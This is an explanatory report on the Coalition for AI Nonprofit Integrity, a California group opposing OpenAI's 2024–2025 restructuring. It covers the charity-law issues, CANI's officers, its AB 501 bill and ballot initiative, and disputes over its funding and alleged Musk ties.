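# The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity: formation, leadership and stated aims

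## What was OpenAI planning, and why could a charity's assets be at stake?

The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) is a small California nonprofit founded to oppose a plan by OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, to free its business from nonprofit control. OpenAI began as a charity, and in December 2024 a charity still governed it. The plan raised the question of who may take over a charity's property when it turns out to be worth billions, and on what terms. Charity law had faced this question before in cases about hospitals and health insurers.

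### From research charity to capped-profit business

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation under Delaware law and based its operations in California. According to the open letter Not for Private Gain (2025), they feared that Google, which answers to shareholders, would otherwise build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. A nonprofit has no owners, and its directors owe their loyalty to the purpose stated in its articles of incorporation, the founding document on file with the state. OpenAI's articles, as quoted in the letter, give its purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" and exclude "the private gain of any person".

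According to the post announcing its plan (OpenAI, 2024), OpenAI received about $137 million in cash from donors, less than a third of it from Musk. By 2019 its leaders thought they would need about $10 billion, far more than donors would give. So they created a for-profit subsidiary controlled by the nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, and any profit above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Investors also signed agreements accepting that the mission came ahead of their returns. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year.

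The nonprofit moved some of its assets into the new subsidiary. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) says that the nonprofit received a capped equity stake in exchange, at a fair market value based on an independent valuation, in addition to its claim to the profits above the caps.

Altman described the arrangement to Congress in May 2023 as a set of safeguards: the nonprofit fully controlled the business, its directors had a legal duty to the mission, most of them were independent, profits were capped, and the nonprofit would govern AGI. His critics quoted that testimony against him two years later.

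### The December 2024 proposal

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI's board published a plan to turn the for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company that has ordinary shareholders but whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. The board explained that investors at the scale OpenAI now required "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness." The nonprofit would exchange its existing interest for shares in the PBC, at a valuation set by independent financial advisers. It would then hire its own staff and pursue charitable work in health care, education and science.

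Under the plan, the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". CalMatters (2025), a California news outlet, observed that OpenAI had stopped short of announcing a transfer of control. But the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) described the original proposal as one that would have removed the nonprofit from overseeing the for-profit business. Fortune reported that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank.

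### How charity law applies

Once a charity's articles dedicate its property to a purpose, its directors cannot use that property for something else, however good their reasons. OpenAI's nonprofit had little property of the usual kind, and it entered 2025 with about $14 million on hand, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Nearly all its value was in its rights over the business, which were its equity, its claim on profits above the caps, and its control. OpenAI's lawyers listed only the equity interests as its principal charitable assets, and much of the later argument was about whether control should also have been listed.

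Because a charity's assets are dedicated to its purpose, directors, employees and investors may not take them for private gain. They may do business with the charity, and the charity may sell what it owns if it gets full value, because it then holds money or shares of equal worth for the same purpose. OpenAI's lawyers relied on this distinction. They contrasted the company with the nonprofit in *Lynch v. Spilman*, a 1967 California case, which allegedly gave charitable assets to its own members for nothing. They argued that paying employees with a share in the business served the mission by attracting talent. They also cited the Mozilla Foundation, a charity that owns the for-profit maker of the Firefox browser, as proof that a charity may lawfully run a business that also enriches others.

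A charity's beneficiaries are usually too many and too scattered to enforce these rules, so the states give the job to their attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are, in her office's words, "all of humanity". California's statute gives its attorney general primary responsibility for protecting charitable assets. It also covers nonprofits incorporated elsewhere that do business or hold assets in the state, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI names the company's nonprofit as one of them. Formally, OpenAI needed each office to promise not to object, and an attorney general who did object could go to court.

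California's first known step came on December 6, 2024, three weeks before OpenAI published its plan, when deputy attorney general Christopher Lamerdin wrote to the company. According to CalMatters, he cited clauses in the articles under which "OpenAI's assets are irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose", and his office's duty "to protect assets held in charitable trust". He asked OpenAI to provide its restructuring plan, explain how it meant to transfer assets out of the nonprofit, and state the value of those assets, all by January 8. The office would not tell CalMatters whether it had received any answers, because the investigation was still open. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had begun her own review on October 9.

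### Fair value or control

Opponents of the plan shared this legal ground but wanted different things from it, and the difference matters for everything CANI later proposed.

Some wanted a fair price paid to charity if OpenAI became a for-profit. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, argued that OpenAI had stopped behaving like a nonprofit and should be made to stop calling itself one. He said whoever took control should pay a premium for that control to a charity wholly separate from OpenAI. His model was Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and eventually gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. In October 2024, Weissman put the premium for OpenAI at $30 billion or more. Fred Blackwell, head of the San Francisco Foundation, took a similar position in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI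 to Make Good on Its Promises* (2025): "We are not opposed to any conversion of nonprofit to for-profit." He wanted a proper accounting for the assets and an independent charity at the end of the process.

On this view, the nonprofit may give up the business if it is paid enough, but the right amount is hard to work out. OpenAI had not published the details of its profit caps, so outsiders could not value the nonprofit's claim on profits above the caps. In February 2025, a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit, but OpenAI's lawyers dismissed the offer as a sham by a competitor. They also rejected the health-care precedents, arguing that these rested on a statute that covers only health facilities.

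Not for Private Gain argued that no price could compensate for the nonprofit's loss of control. It said OpenAI's purpose is to make sure that AGI goes well for humanity, and that raising money for good causes is no substitute. The nonprofit could do more for that purpose by controlling one of the world's leading AI companies than by spending the proceeds from a sale of that control. The paper also argued that public enforcement would suffer. Attorneys general supervise charities, so they would lose their oversight of the business once the nonprofit no longer controlled it. Only the PBC's shareholders could then sue over the balance between profit and public benefit, and they would have strong reason to favor profit.

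OpenAI replied that a charity would not shape AGI either if the company it controlled could not raise money. Its lawyers wrote that many investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the unusual structure, and that rivals with no charitable mission were spending tens of billions of dollars a year. This is a serious argument for ordinary shares and against profit caps, but a weaker one for ending nonprofit control, since OpenAI later adopted a plan that removed the caps and kept nonprofit control.

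The two demands can also conflict. After OpenAI promised in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge, its lawyers told California that a valuation based on a change of control was no longer needed. But the nonprofit was still giving up its claim on profits above the caps, and someone had to value that claim.

### The other opponents

CANI was one opponent among several.

- Musk, who by then ran a competing AI company, sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024 for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.
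- EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 California nonprofits, foundations and labor groups, petitioned attorney general Rob Bonta in April 2025 to protect OpenAI's charitable assets.
- Not for Private Gain, published the same month, carried the names of legal scholars, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees, among them Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton.

Musk's lawyers had asked California to join his lawsuit against OpenAI, but the attorney general's office declined in April 2025. Tong reports in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that the office said Musk had not shown how his action would benefit the public, and that he appeared to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes.

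*Musk v. Altman* went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, repeatedly said "You can't steal a charity", the Daily Journal reported, and compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had attached no strings to his donations and that the company had to restructure to compete. On May 18, a nine-member advisory jury found unanimously, in under two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims, Fortune (2026) reported. The jury did not decide whether anyone had breached a charitable trust. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder (2026).

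### The outcome

OpenAI gave way on control on May 5, 2025, when it announced that the nonprofit would continue to oversee the business after its conversion to a PBC. On October 28 both attorneys general said they would not object, in return for conditions OpenAI had accepted, and the restructuring closed. On questions of safety and security, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a model's release. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control. The comparison below draws on Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which calls the result a substantial improvement on the original proposal but still contrary to the charitable mission.

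| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the whole business | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints and can remove the PBC's directors; approves safety and security decisions |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Of the whole business, through the nonprofit | None | Of the nonprofit's remaining powers and OpenAI's compliance with the conditions |
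| Nonprofit's stake | About 2% of equity, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold |

In late 2026 the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, by two members of EyesOnOpenAI (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026), points out that the foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still choose the board, because its power comes from a special class of shares. A tax filing valued its holdings at $167 billion at the end of 2025, which made it the largest charity in the United States. Critics doubt that the control is real. When the restructuring closed, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)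 that the control "is illusory", because no one had seen the nonprofit impose its values on the business. Aguilar and Bracy also write that no independent appraiser confirmed that the foundation received fair value. Delaware did hire an outside financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyze the deal, but the state's announcement gives no figure for what the nonprofit gave up, and California's agreement relies on information from OpenAI that the terms were fair. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. The following month, Aguilar and Bracy reported that California's attorney general had confirmed to their coalition that his office was still investigating the company.

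## When was CANI formed, and who founded and led it?

CANI became a legal entity on January 15, 2025, nineteen days after OpenAI published its restructuring plan. California's business registry records this date and lists CANI as a nonprofit public benefit corporation, the state's legal form for a charity. Its address is in San Rafael, north of San Francisco.

Some accounts put CANI's formation in late 2024, perhaps because OpenAI's plan came out that December. No known filing, statement or press report shows the group at work before January 15. Somebody must have done some planning by then, if only to settle on a name and find a lawyer, and CANI moved quickly afterward. Politico's *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links to proposal* (2025) dates to February a state bill that CANI sponsored, which in California means that CANI proposed the bill and campaigned for it. (The San Francisco Standard,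 a local news site, dates the bill to March.)

Opposition to the restructuring had begun before OpenAI published its plan, so CANI's founders may well have been talking to each other in the autumn of 2024. There is no public record of any such talks, and the earliest documented date is January 15.

### What the state filing establishes

The filing lists Jeffrey Mark Gardner as chief executive. It lists Joel Aurora, a lawyer at Nielsen Merksamer Parrinello Gross & Leoni, as chief financial officer, secretary and registered agent (the person who accepts legal papers on a corporation's behalf).

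California's nonprofit law lets one person hold several offices, but it requires at least two officers because the president or chair of the board cannot also be the secretary or the finance chief. Politico called Gardner CANI's president, while The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* called him its chair. The same law probably explains the difference. Unless a nonprofit's own rules provide otherwise, its president is its chief executive, or its chair is if it has no president, so "president", "chair" and "chief executive" can all describe one job.

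A list of officers is weak evidence of who is in charge. The board of directors has the final say in a California nonprofit, and the state's form lists officers, not directors. A nonprofit has no owners, so it has no shareholder register. The articles of incorporation would not establish who had the idea for the group, because a single person can sign them, often a lawyer acting for a client. A charity's full federal tax return does list its directors, but CANI was too new to have filed one when reporters first looked into it in the spring of 2025.

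Nielsen Merksamer specializes in political and election law and has an office in San Rafael, which may be why CANI had an address there although its chief executive lived in New York. Aurora's three roles are ones that a lawyer might take on to keep a client's records and accounts in order. They give him legal responsibilities but do not show whether he chose CANI's aims or set its strategy.

### Becky Warren and Poornima Ramarao

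Most of CANI's statements to the press about itself came from its spokesperson, Becky Warren. She told Politico that CANI was a "grassroots" organization, and that groups set up to develop human-level AI for humanity's benefit should stay true to that mission. She also cited support from prominent AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun (then at Meta) and Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley), but did not describe any of them as a founder or director.

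None of the sources found names a founder of CANI. Tech Report, a technology news site, comes closest, describing the group as "founded by nonprofits, researchers, and consumer advocates" without identifying any of them. That may be right, but it can't be checked against the state filing, which doesn't list founding organizations.

Poornima Ramarao later became publicly associated with CANI by fronting its proposed ballot initiative. She is the mother of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI engineer and whistleblower. Balaji died in 2024. Fortune reported that San Francisco authorities found his death was a suicide. His family disputes that finding and, according to Politico, believes he was murdered.

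Ramarao's connection to CANI seems to predate the initiative, since Warren had named Balaji's family among the group's funders by May 2025. But the state filing does not list her as an officer. California also requires an initiative's official proponent to be an individual voter, so an organization has to find a person to put its measure forward. Her public role is good evidence that she supported the measure, but much weaker evidence about who ran CANI and no evidence that she founded it.

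### OpenAI's allegation about Gardner

OpenAI at first dealt with Gardner as the head of the organization. In the letter that Politico reported on May 1, 2025, OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary, a former chief of staff to Governor Gavin Newsom, asked to meet with the coalition and its president. She also asked whether CANI was affiliated or coordinating with Musk or anyone else campaigning against the restructuring.

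By July the company was questioning whether he led CANI. The company's complaint to California's Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), which enforces the state's lobbying rules, raised the possibility that CANI had a "fictitious responsible person". That phrase comes from BlockBeats' *OpenAI is accused of having ties to Musk and violating lobbying rules*, a short summary of a Politico story, and may not be the complaint's own wording.

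The San Francisco Standard then investigated OpenAI's dealings with its critics. It reported that Gardner lived in New York and was an instructor for the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits*, which relays the Standard's findings, reports that OpenAI had sent him requests for documents and called him a "prop" used to "hide the true identity" of one of its opponents.

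OpenAI had inferred a tie between Gardner and Musk, partly from the name of the company that owned Gardner's house. Gardner denied any such tie. Warren had already told Politico in May that CANI was "not a Musk group" and that OpenAI was trying to distract from the issue. In these replies, neither Gardner nor Warren explained how CANI chose Gardner or who sat on its board.

The allegation that Gardner was "fictitious" was wrong if it meant that he did not exist, since he spoke to a reporter. The claim that he was a figurehead is harder to test. OpenAI had some reason to wonder who else was involved, because exam tutors in New York do not usually head California corporations that have a well-connected political law firm and, within weeks, a bill in the legislature. But people with no background in politics do start campaigns, and they usually hire professionals to get a bill written. The published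 accounts cite no document or witness showing that anyone else gave Gardner instructions. Even if someone did, that person may not have been Musk or anyone else with a stake in a rival company.

CANI did not publish the names of its directors or say who started it, which would have answered much of this. A private group has no general duty to do so, and people who oppose a company of OpenAI's size may have good reasons to stay out of view, especially once OpenAI began demanding documents from its critics. Without that disclosure, the question stayed open. In February 2026, more than a year after the incorporation, Politico still described CANI as anonymous. Gardner, Aurora and Warren had all been publicly named by then, so the description most likely refers to whoever stood behind them.

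### The confusion with EyesOnOpenAI

Some online profiles wrongly describe CANI as having more than 50 member organizations and the backing of the San Francisco Foundation, a large Bay Area grantmaker. Both details are true of EyesOnOpenAI, the separate coalition that petitioned California's attorney general.

Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), a May 2026 press release, attributes the 50-plus members to EyesOnOpenAI. The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of technology projects with a public purpose, lists that coalition's parent organization as TechEquity, a California advocacy group. CANI and EyesOnOpenAI are easy to confuse because both date from 2025, call themselves coalitions, and wanted OpenAI's charitable assets kept for charitable purposes.

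Reporters covering the dispute at the time also distinguished CANI from the groups petitioning the attorney general. The Standard listed the San Francisco Foundation among the groups that organized open letters to the attorney general, and separately identified CANI as the group that helped write a bill, in a passage quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #14*. Politico likewise described CANI and the nonprofits and labor groups petitioning the attorney general as separate sources of pressure on OpenAI.

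California lets a nonprofit corporation operate with no members, so the word "coalition" in CANI's name does not show that it had any. CANI may have had member organizations, but the 50 or so in those profiles are not evidence that it did.

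## What did CANI say it wanted, and what laws did it propose?

CANI's earliest known statements of its aims date from May 1, 2025. Becky Warren told Politico that CANI held to "a simple principle": a group founded to build human-level AI for everyone's good has to keep to that purpose. According to *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links to proposal*, CANI called on its website for OpenAI's hundreds of billions of dollars in assets to serve nonprofit purposes.

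Critics who wanted a fair price for the nonprofit's business and critics who wanted the nonprofit to keep control could both have agreed with that. The laws CANI backed were more specific and put control first. One was AB 501, a bill in the state legislature. The other was a ballot initiative, a proposed law that goes to a public vote if enough registered voters sign a petition. Neither became law.

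### What AB 501 would have done

Press accounts disagree about when AB 501 appeared because Assemblymember Diane Papan, its author, used the same bill number for several unrelated proposals. The legislative history in CalMatters' *AB 501* (2026) settles the dates:

- **February 10, 2025:** Papan introduced a minor bill about how many people must sign the founding papers of certain nonprofits.
- **March 24:** She replaced it with restrictions on nonprofits like OpenAI's.
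- **April 3:** She replaced those restrictions with a rule on how creditors advertise the sale of an aircraft to recover an unpaid bill.

The text aimed at OpenAI therefore lasted ten days, and no committee voted on it. Politico was right that the bill dates from February but wrong that Papan gutted it in March, so CANI had about ten weeks after its incorporation, not four, to get its proposal into the legislature.

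The March text did not mention OpenAI. It restricted any "startup venture capital nonprofit", which it defined as a charity that met at least three of these conditions within ten years:

- It took in $100 million or more over any five years.
- It created, owned or controlled for-profit companies that had raised more than $1 billion from outside, or in which another for-profit held a stake.
- Its current or former officers, directors or employees had received or been offered a stake in such a company.
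- Most of its directors left within twelve months.
- It paid its officers, directors and key employees more than $5 million in a year.
- Pay made up more than 75% of its expenses in a year.

Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025) mentioned only the revenue condition, but a charity could qualify without meeting it. OpenAI's nonprofit qualified on other grounds because it controlled a company that had raised many billions of dollars, employees had stakes in that company, and most of the nonprofit's directors left their seats in November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman and then reinstated him. The nonprofit probably also met the revenue condition, since donors had given it about $137 million.

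The conditions seem to have been written with OpenAI in mind, but they could also have applied to other charities. Four of the six have nothing to do with owning a company, so a large medical charity with well-paid managers and a big payroll might have qualified without a for-profit subsidiary.

The bill prohibited these charities from converting into for-profit entities. That alone would not have stopped OpenAI's plan, because the nonprofit would have remained a nonprofit while its subsidiary became a PBC.

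The limit on asset transfers was the main obstacle to the December 2024 plan. Under the bill, a charity could not transfer a total of more than $100 million in assets to a for-profit buyer over five years. Transfers included exchanges and partial losses of control, and the buyer could be the charity's own subsidiary. Under the plan, the nonprofit would have exchanged its interest in the business for shares in the PBC and lost control of the business. The bill made no exception for transfers at a fair price or for deals that the attorney general approved.

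The same limit would probably have prohibited the October 2025 compromise. Although that deal left the nonprofit in control, the nonprofit exchanged its claim on profits above the caps for shares, and that claim was surely worth more than $100 million.

Even if the bill had passed in 2025, it might have taken effect too late to affect OpenAI's restructuring, which the company completed on October 28, 2025. A California statute normally takes effect on the January 1 after it passes, unless two-thirds of each house vote to make it effective immediately. The March text had no clause to do that, though Papan could have added one.

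### Why Papan dropped the text

Bloomberg Law's *California Bill to Block OpenAI's For-Profit Move Gutted* (2025) reported that Papan made the April change without an announcement. According to Politico, she said she needed more time to work on the bill. The restrictions never returned to AB 501. In January 2026 Papan turned it into a bill against people who file false liens (claims on someone's property) to harass officials and businesses. It passed both houses without a vote against it, and the governor signed it on September 27, 2026.

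In *Bill that would have blocked OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit*, the AI critic Gary Marcus repeated a rumor that Altman had called Papan just before the change. He gave no source and asked reporters to find out what had happened. Politico's account a month later does not mention a call.

Papan's method is not suspicious in itself, since she had put the restrictions into the bill the same way. But her explanation is incomplete, because a legislator who only needs more time can postpone a hearing and leave the text in place. She may have had doubts about the drafting, met opposition from other nonprofits or colleagues, or listened to OpenAI, which was entitled to lobby her, but none of this shows that Altman called.

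### The open letter

Supporters of AB 501 collected signatures online for an open letter, and after April 3 they added a postscript expressing shock at the change. Marcus signed what he called a petition for the bill, evidently this letter, and listed Stuart Russell, Yann LeCun and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig among the other signatories.

CANI may well have organized the letter. It sponsored the bill, and Warren later named Russell and LeCun as supporters of the group and Lessig as one of its funders. But neither Marcus nor Politico identifies an organizer, and people can campaign for a bill without working for its sponsor. The names overlap, so Warren may have been counting people who signed the letter as CANI supporters, though their signatures showed support for the bill and not necessarily for the group.

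### The initiative as filed

On December 1, 2025, about five weeks after OpenAI completed its restructuring, Poornima Ramarao filed initiative 25-0032 with the attorney general's office. Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)* names CANI as the campaign's sponsor. The initiative was one of several AI measures proposed for the November 2026 ballot, including one from OpenAI, according to Ballotpedia News (2025).

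The original version, as Ballotpedia summarizes it, covered an organization that met all four of these criteria:

- It is or was registered as a nonprofit corporation.
- Its founding or governing documents give its mission as scientific or technological research for the benefit of humanity or the public good.
- Its assets are worth more than $1 billion.
- It does such research or has controlled entities that do.

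OpenAI's nonprofit seems to fit. Its articles promise AGI that benefits all of humanity, it controls a company that does AI research, and its stake in that company was worth about $130 billion.

The initiative would have created a Charitable Research Oversight Board inside California's Department of Justice, with seven to nine members, including a Nobel laureate, two tenured professors and up to two former employees of an organization the board supervised. Three other seats would have gone to people who had written proposals for how such organizations could best fulfill their missions, or to those people's representatives.

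The board's main tool would have been a "charitable encumbrance", a permanent restriction requiring that anything a covered organization held, developed or transferred serve the charitable purpose originally intended for it. Somewhat like a right of way over land, the restriction would have remained in force when the asset changed hands. For OpenAI, this could have meant that technology the nonprofit moved into its subsidiary in 2019 still had to serve the charitable mission, regardless of who later owned shares in the company. The board, the attorney general or a plaintiff with standing (a legally recognized stake in the matter) could have enforced the restriction.

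The board could also have reversed conversions from nonprofit to for-profit status, including any since January 1, 2024. Ballotpedia News gave OpenAI as an example. The details of a reversal are less clear. OpenAI's nonprofit had not become a for-profit, so the board would first have had to treat the October deal as a conversion. It might then have restored the nonprofit's claim on profits above the caps and taken back ordinary shares that investors had received. Investors would almost certainly have sued, because the US Constitution limits a state's power to undo contracts and take property.

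### The rewritten initiative

Voters never had a chance to sign a petition for the December version. Ramarao submitted a 52-page replacement on January 5, 2026, so accounts that rely on the December text are out of date. *California Charitable Fraud Prevention Act* (Ramarao, 2026) has no $1 billion threshold, no "charitable encumbrance" and no power for the board to reverse past conversions. A court could cancel transactions that violated the new law, but the October 2025 restructuring came before it. In effect, the campaign had switched from trying to undo the restructuring to trying to regulate the resulting company.

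The new version covered research charities that had converted to for-profits, moved substantial assets into one or kept control of one. It also covered the for-profits involved, so it would have applied to both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's for-profit company. The governor and four other elected state officials would have appointed a seven-member board, mostly from a list of experts. People with financial ties to a covered organization or one of its significant competitors could not have served, which would have excluded anyone paid by Elon Musk's AI company.

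Several provisions dealt directly with whether the nonprofit's control was real:

- **Control as an asset.** OpenAI's lawyers had listed only equity among the nonprofit's principal charitable assets. The initiative declared control a charitable asset in its own right. The nonprofit could give it up only if a court found, among other things, that the change suited the mission and that charity received fair value or a special fee.
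- **Independent directors.** At least three-quarters of the nonprofit's directors had to be independent of the company, and anyone who had sat on the company's board in the previous three years did not count as independent. Since the two boards still share all but one member, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports, the foundation would have had to replace most of its directors. They could not have qualified simply by resigning from the company's board.
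- **A duty to use control.** Directors had to block company decisions that went against the mission, and could be personally liable if they failed in that duty.

Another part went well beyond charity law. It would have required a covered organization working on advanced AI to get the board's approval before training a significantly more capable system, releasing one to many more people or greatly increasing its computing power. The board would normally have had 90 days to decide. An organization that expanded without approval could have had to pay up to $10 million per violation, plus any profit from it.

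### How the petition failed

The attorney general's office issued the official title and summary on February 4, 2026, and Ramarao could then start collecting signatures. She had to submit 546,651 signatures, equal to 5% of the votes cast for governor in 2022, by August 3, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026).

She had much less time to reach the November 2026 ballot. Officials had recommended submitting signatures by April 17, ten weeks after collection could begin, to leave time for checking them. The California Secretary of State (2026) settled that ballot on June 25, announcing that nine initiatives had qualified.

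Ramarao's initiative was not among the nine. On August 14, state elections analyst Joan Hackeling notified county officials that the petition had failed because it had fewer signatures than the law required (*Initiative*, 2026). The notice does not give the number submitted, so the campaign may have submitted too few or none at all.

| | AB 501, March 2025 | Initiative, December 2025 | Initiative, January 2026 |
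|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | No transfers above $100 million to for-profits | Assets stay tied to their original purpose | Nonprofit keeps control unless a court agrees; independent directors; approval for more capable AI |
| Effect on OpenAI's restructuring | Prohibited, if the law took effect in time | Board could reverse it | Restructuring stands, under closer supervision |
| What happened | Papan removed the text after ten days | Ramarao replaced the text | Too few signatures |

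### Price, control and the need for capital

AB 501 would have done little for critics who mainly wanted a fair price, because it would have barred the charities it covered from making a deal like the Blue Cross of California conversion at any price. The bill also would not have made the nonprofit's control more effective, because it set no rules for who sat on the board or how board members used their power.

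OpenAI's argument that it could not raise enough money without ordinary shares also applied more strongly to the bill than to any other proposal. The bill would probably have ruled out even the October 2025 deal, which allowed such shares and left the nonprofit in charge. If OpenAI had then fallen behind its rivals for lack of money, the nonprofit would have kept full control of a less valuable and less influential company.

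An investor's conditions do not change what a charity's directors may do with its property, as supporters of AB 501 could point out. But existing law already let the directors exchange property for something of equal value. AB 501 would have taken that option away, even where a deal helped the mission.

The rewritten initiative did more for both groups of critics by protecting the nonprofit's control and requiring fair value or the special fee if the nonprofit later gave up that control. It did not revisit whether the foundation had received enough in October 2025.

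It also left OpenAI more room to raise money. The foundation chooses the company's board through a special class of shares, so the company could probably have sold ordinary shares without going to court. But investors would have faced new risks. Any California resident could have sued over a violation and kept between 25% and 50% of the money recovered. A company would also have owed a "recapture fee" at least equal to the market value of its charitable assets if five of the oversight board's seven members voted to revoke its certificate of compliance and it did not regain the certificate within a year. For OpenAI, that fee could have exceeded $100 billion. OpenAI could have argued that it never agreed to such a fee in its 2025 settlement with California, and courts would have had to decide whether the state could impose one afterward.

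The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-032* (2026), a nonpartisan review for voters, said it was unclear whether the state and federal constitutions would allow every provision of the proposal. It estimated that the proposal would cost the state millions to tens of millions of dollars a year, possibly rising to the low hundreds of millions, and that fees and penalties would cover most of this. It also said companies might change their California operations in response.

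The best argument against the rewritten initiative is that OpenAI would have needed a state board's approval to train more powerful systems, while Google, Anthropic and Musk's company would not, because they did not start as charities. If such systems are dangerous enough to need approval, it makes little sense to exempt most of the companies building them. Supporters could reply that only OpenAI had accepted donations and tax exemption on a promise to benefit humanity, and that the state was entitled to hold it to that promise. This justifies strict oversight of OpenAI's mission, but an approval process that slowed only OpenAI could have let companies with no such mission overtake it.

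Mistakes in the text would also have been hard to fix. One clause let a single director sit on both boards if that director was independent. But the definition of "independent" excluded anyone on the company's board, so no one could have used the exception. The legislature could have strengthened the law by a simple majority, but loosening the independence rules would have required going back to the voters. Repairing that clause might have counted as loosening them.

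## Who paid for CANI, and was it tied to Elon Musk?

No public evidence shows that Musk paid for CANI. The group's only known funders are the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the family of Suchir Balaji, both of whom Becky Warren named in May 2025. Between May 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI tried to find out who else had paid through a letter, a subpoena and two complaints to a state regulator.

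### The letter and the reply

In a letter for OpenAI, Ann O'Leary accused Musk of "a coordinated campaign via bad-faith tactics" and asked CANI to disclose its funding. According to *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links to proposal*, she said she was suspicious because several of CANI's positions "echo themes and language" from Musk's efforts. Three weeks earlier, in counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) had called his offer for the nonprofit a "fake takeover bid" and asked the court to stop further attacks.

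The similarity between CANI's arguments and Musk's is weak evidence of a tie. Everyone who opposed the restructuring drew on the same charity law and the same promises in OpenAI's articles of incorporation, including groups with no known tie to Musk. CANI's bill, AB 501, would have hampered OpenAI, Musk's competitor, but its limit on transfers to for-profit buyers would probably have blocked his own bid for OpenAI too.

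Warren replied that "the coalition is not funded by Elon Musk", but her denial does not cover his associates or other rivals of OpenAI. She said the funders "included" Lessig and the Balaji family, so there may have been others. Politico's report gives no amounts, relies on Warren for both names, and includes no comment from Lessig or the family.

Lessig's opposition to OpenAI's plans is easier to confirm. In August 2025 he signed an open letter asking the company to be more transparent about its restructuring. Encode (2025), an AI policy nonprofit, lists the letter's organizers as EyesOnOpenAI, the watchdog group The Midas Project, and the lead writers of Not for Private Gain. His signature makes it plausible that he gave to CANI but does not confirm that he did.

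Musk had publicly questioned whether Balaji's death was a suicide, and Balaji's family had appealed to him to investigate further. Neither fact shows that he gave money to the family or to CANI.

CANI's visible spending doesn't point to a billionaire either. A few well-off donors could have covered the political law firm and the spokesperson. Collecting enough signatures for a California initiative usually costs millions of dollars, and CANI's petition fell short. Musk could easily have paid for a full signature drive. But a rich donor might also have lost interest once OpenAI completed its restructuring.

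### The subpoenas

Musk's lawsuit let OpenAI demand documents from people outside the case. In a federal civil case, a party's lawyers can issue a subpoena without asking the judge first. If the recipient objects, the lawyers have to ask a court to enforce the subpoena.

CANI seems to have been one of the first nonprofits OpenAI tried to subpoena. Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025), which summarizes a Politico story, says OpenAI had tried to subpoena the group by July. Encode and The Midas Project received subpoenas in August. Field's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (2025) says at least seven nonprofits had disclosed subpoenas by October. The others were the San Francisco Foundation, the corporate accountability group Ekō, the Future of Life Institute, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST).

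Shrivastava (2025), in *Why OpenAI Is Subpoenaing AI Nonprofits*, reports that OpenAI asked CANI and Encode for documents on whether Musk or Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had been involved in founding them. The Midas Project received a much broader subpoena, covering every funder, with dates and amounts, and all its communications about OpenAI's governance. OpenAI also reportedly subpoenaed LASST for information about CANI's bill, AB 501.

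None of these reports says whether CANI handed anything over. Encode refused to, saying that Musk did not fund it. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said OpenAI had not responded.

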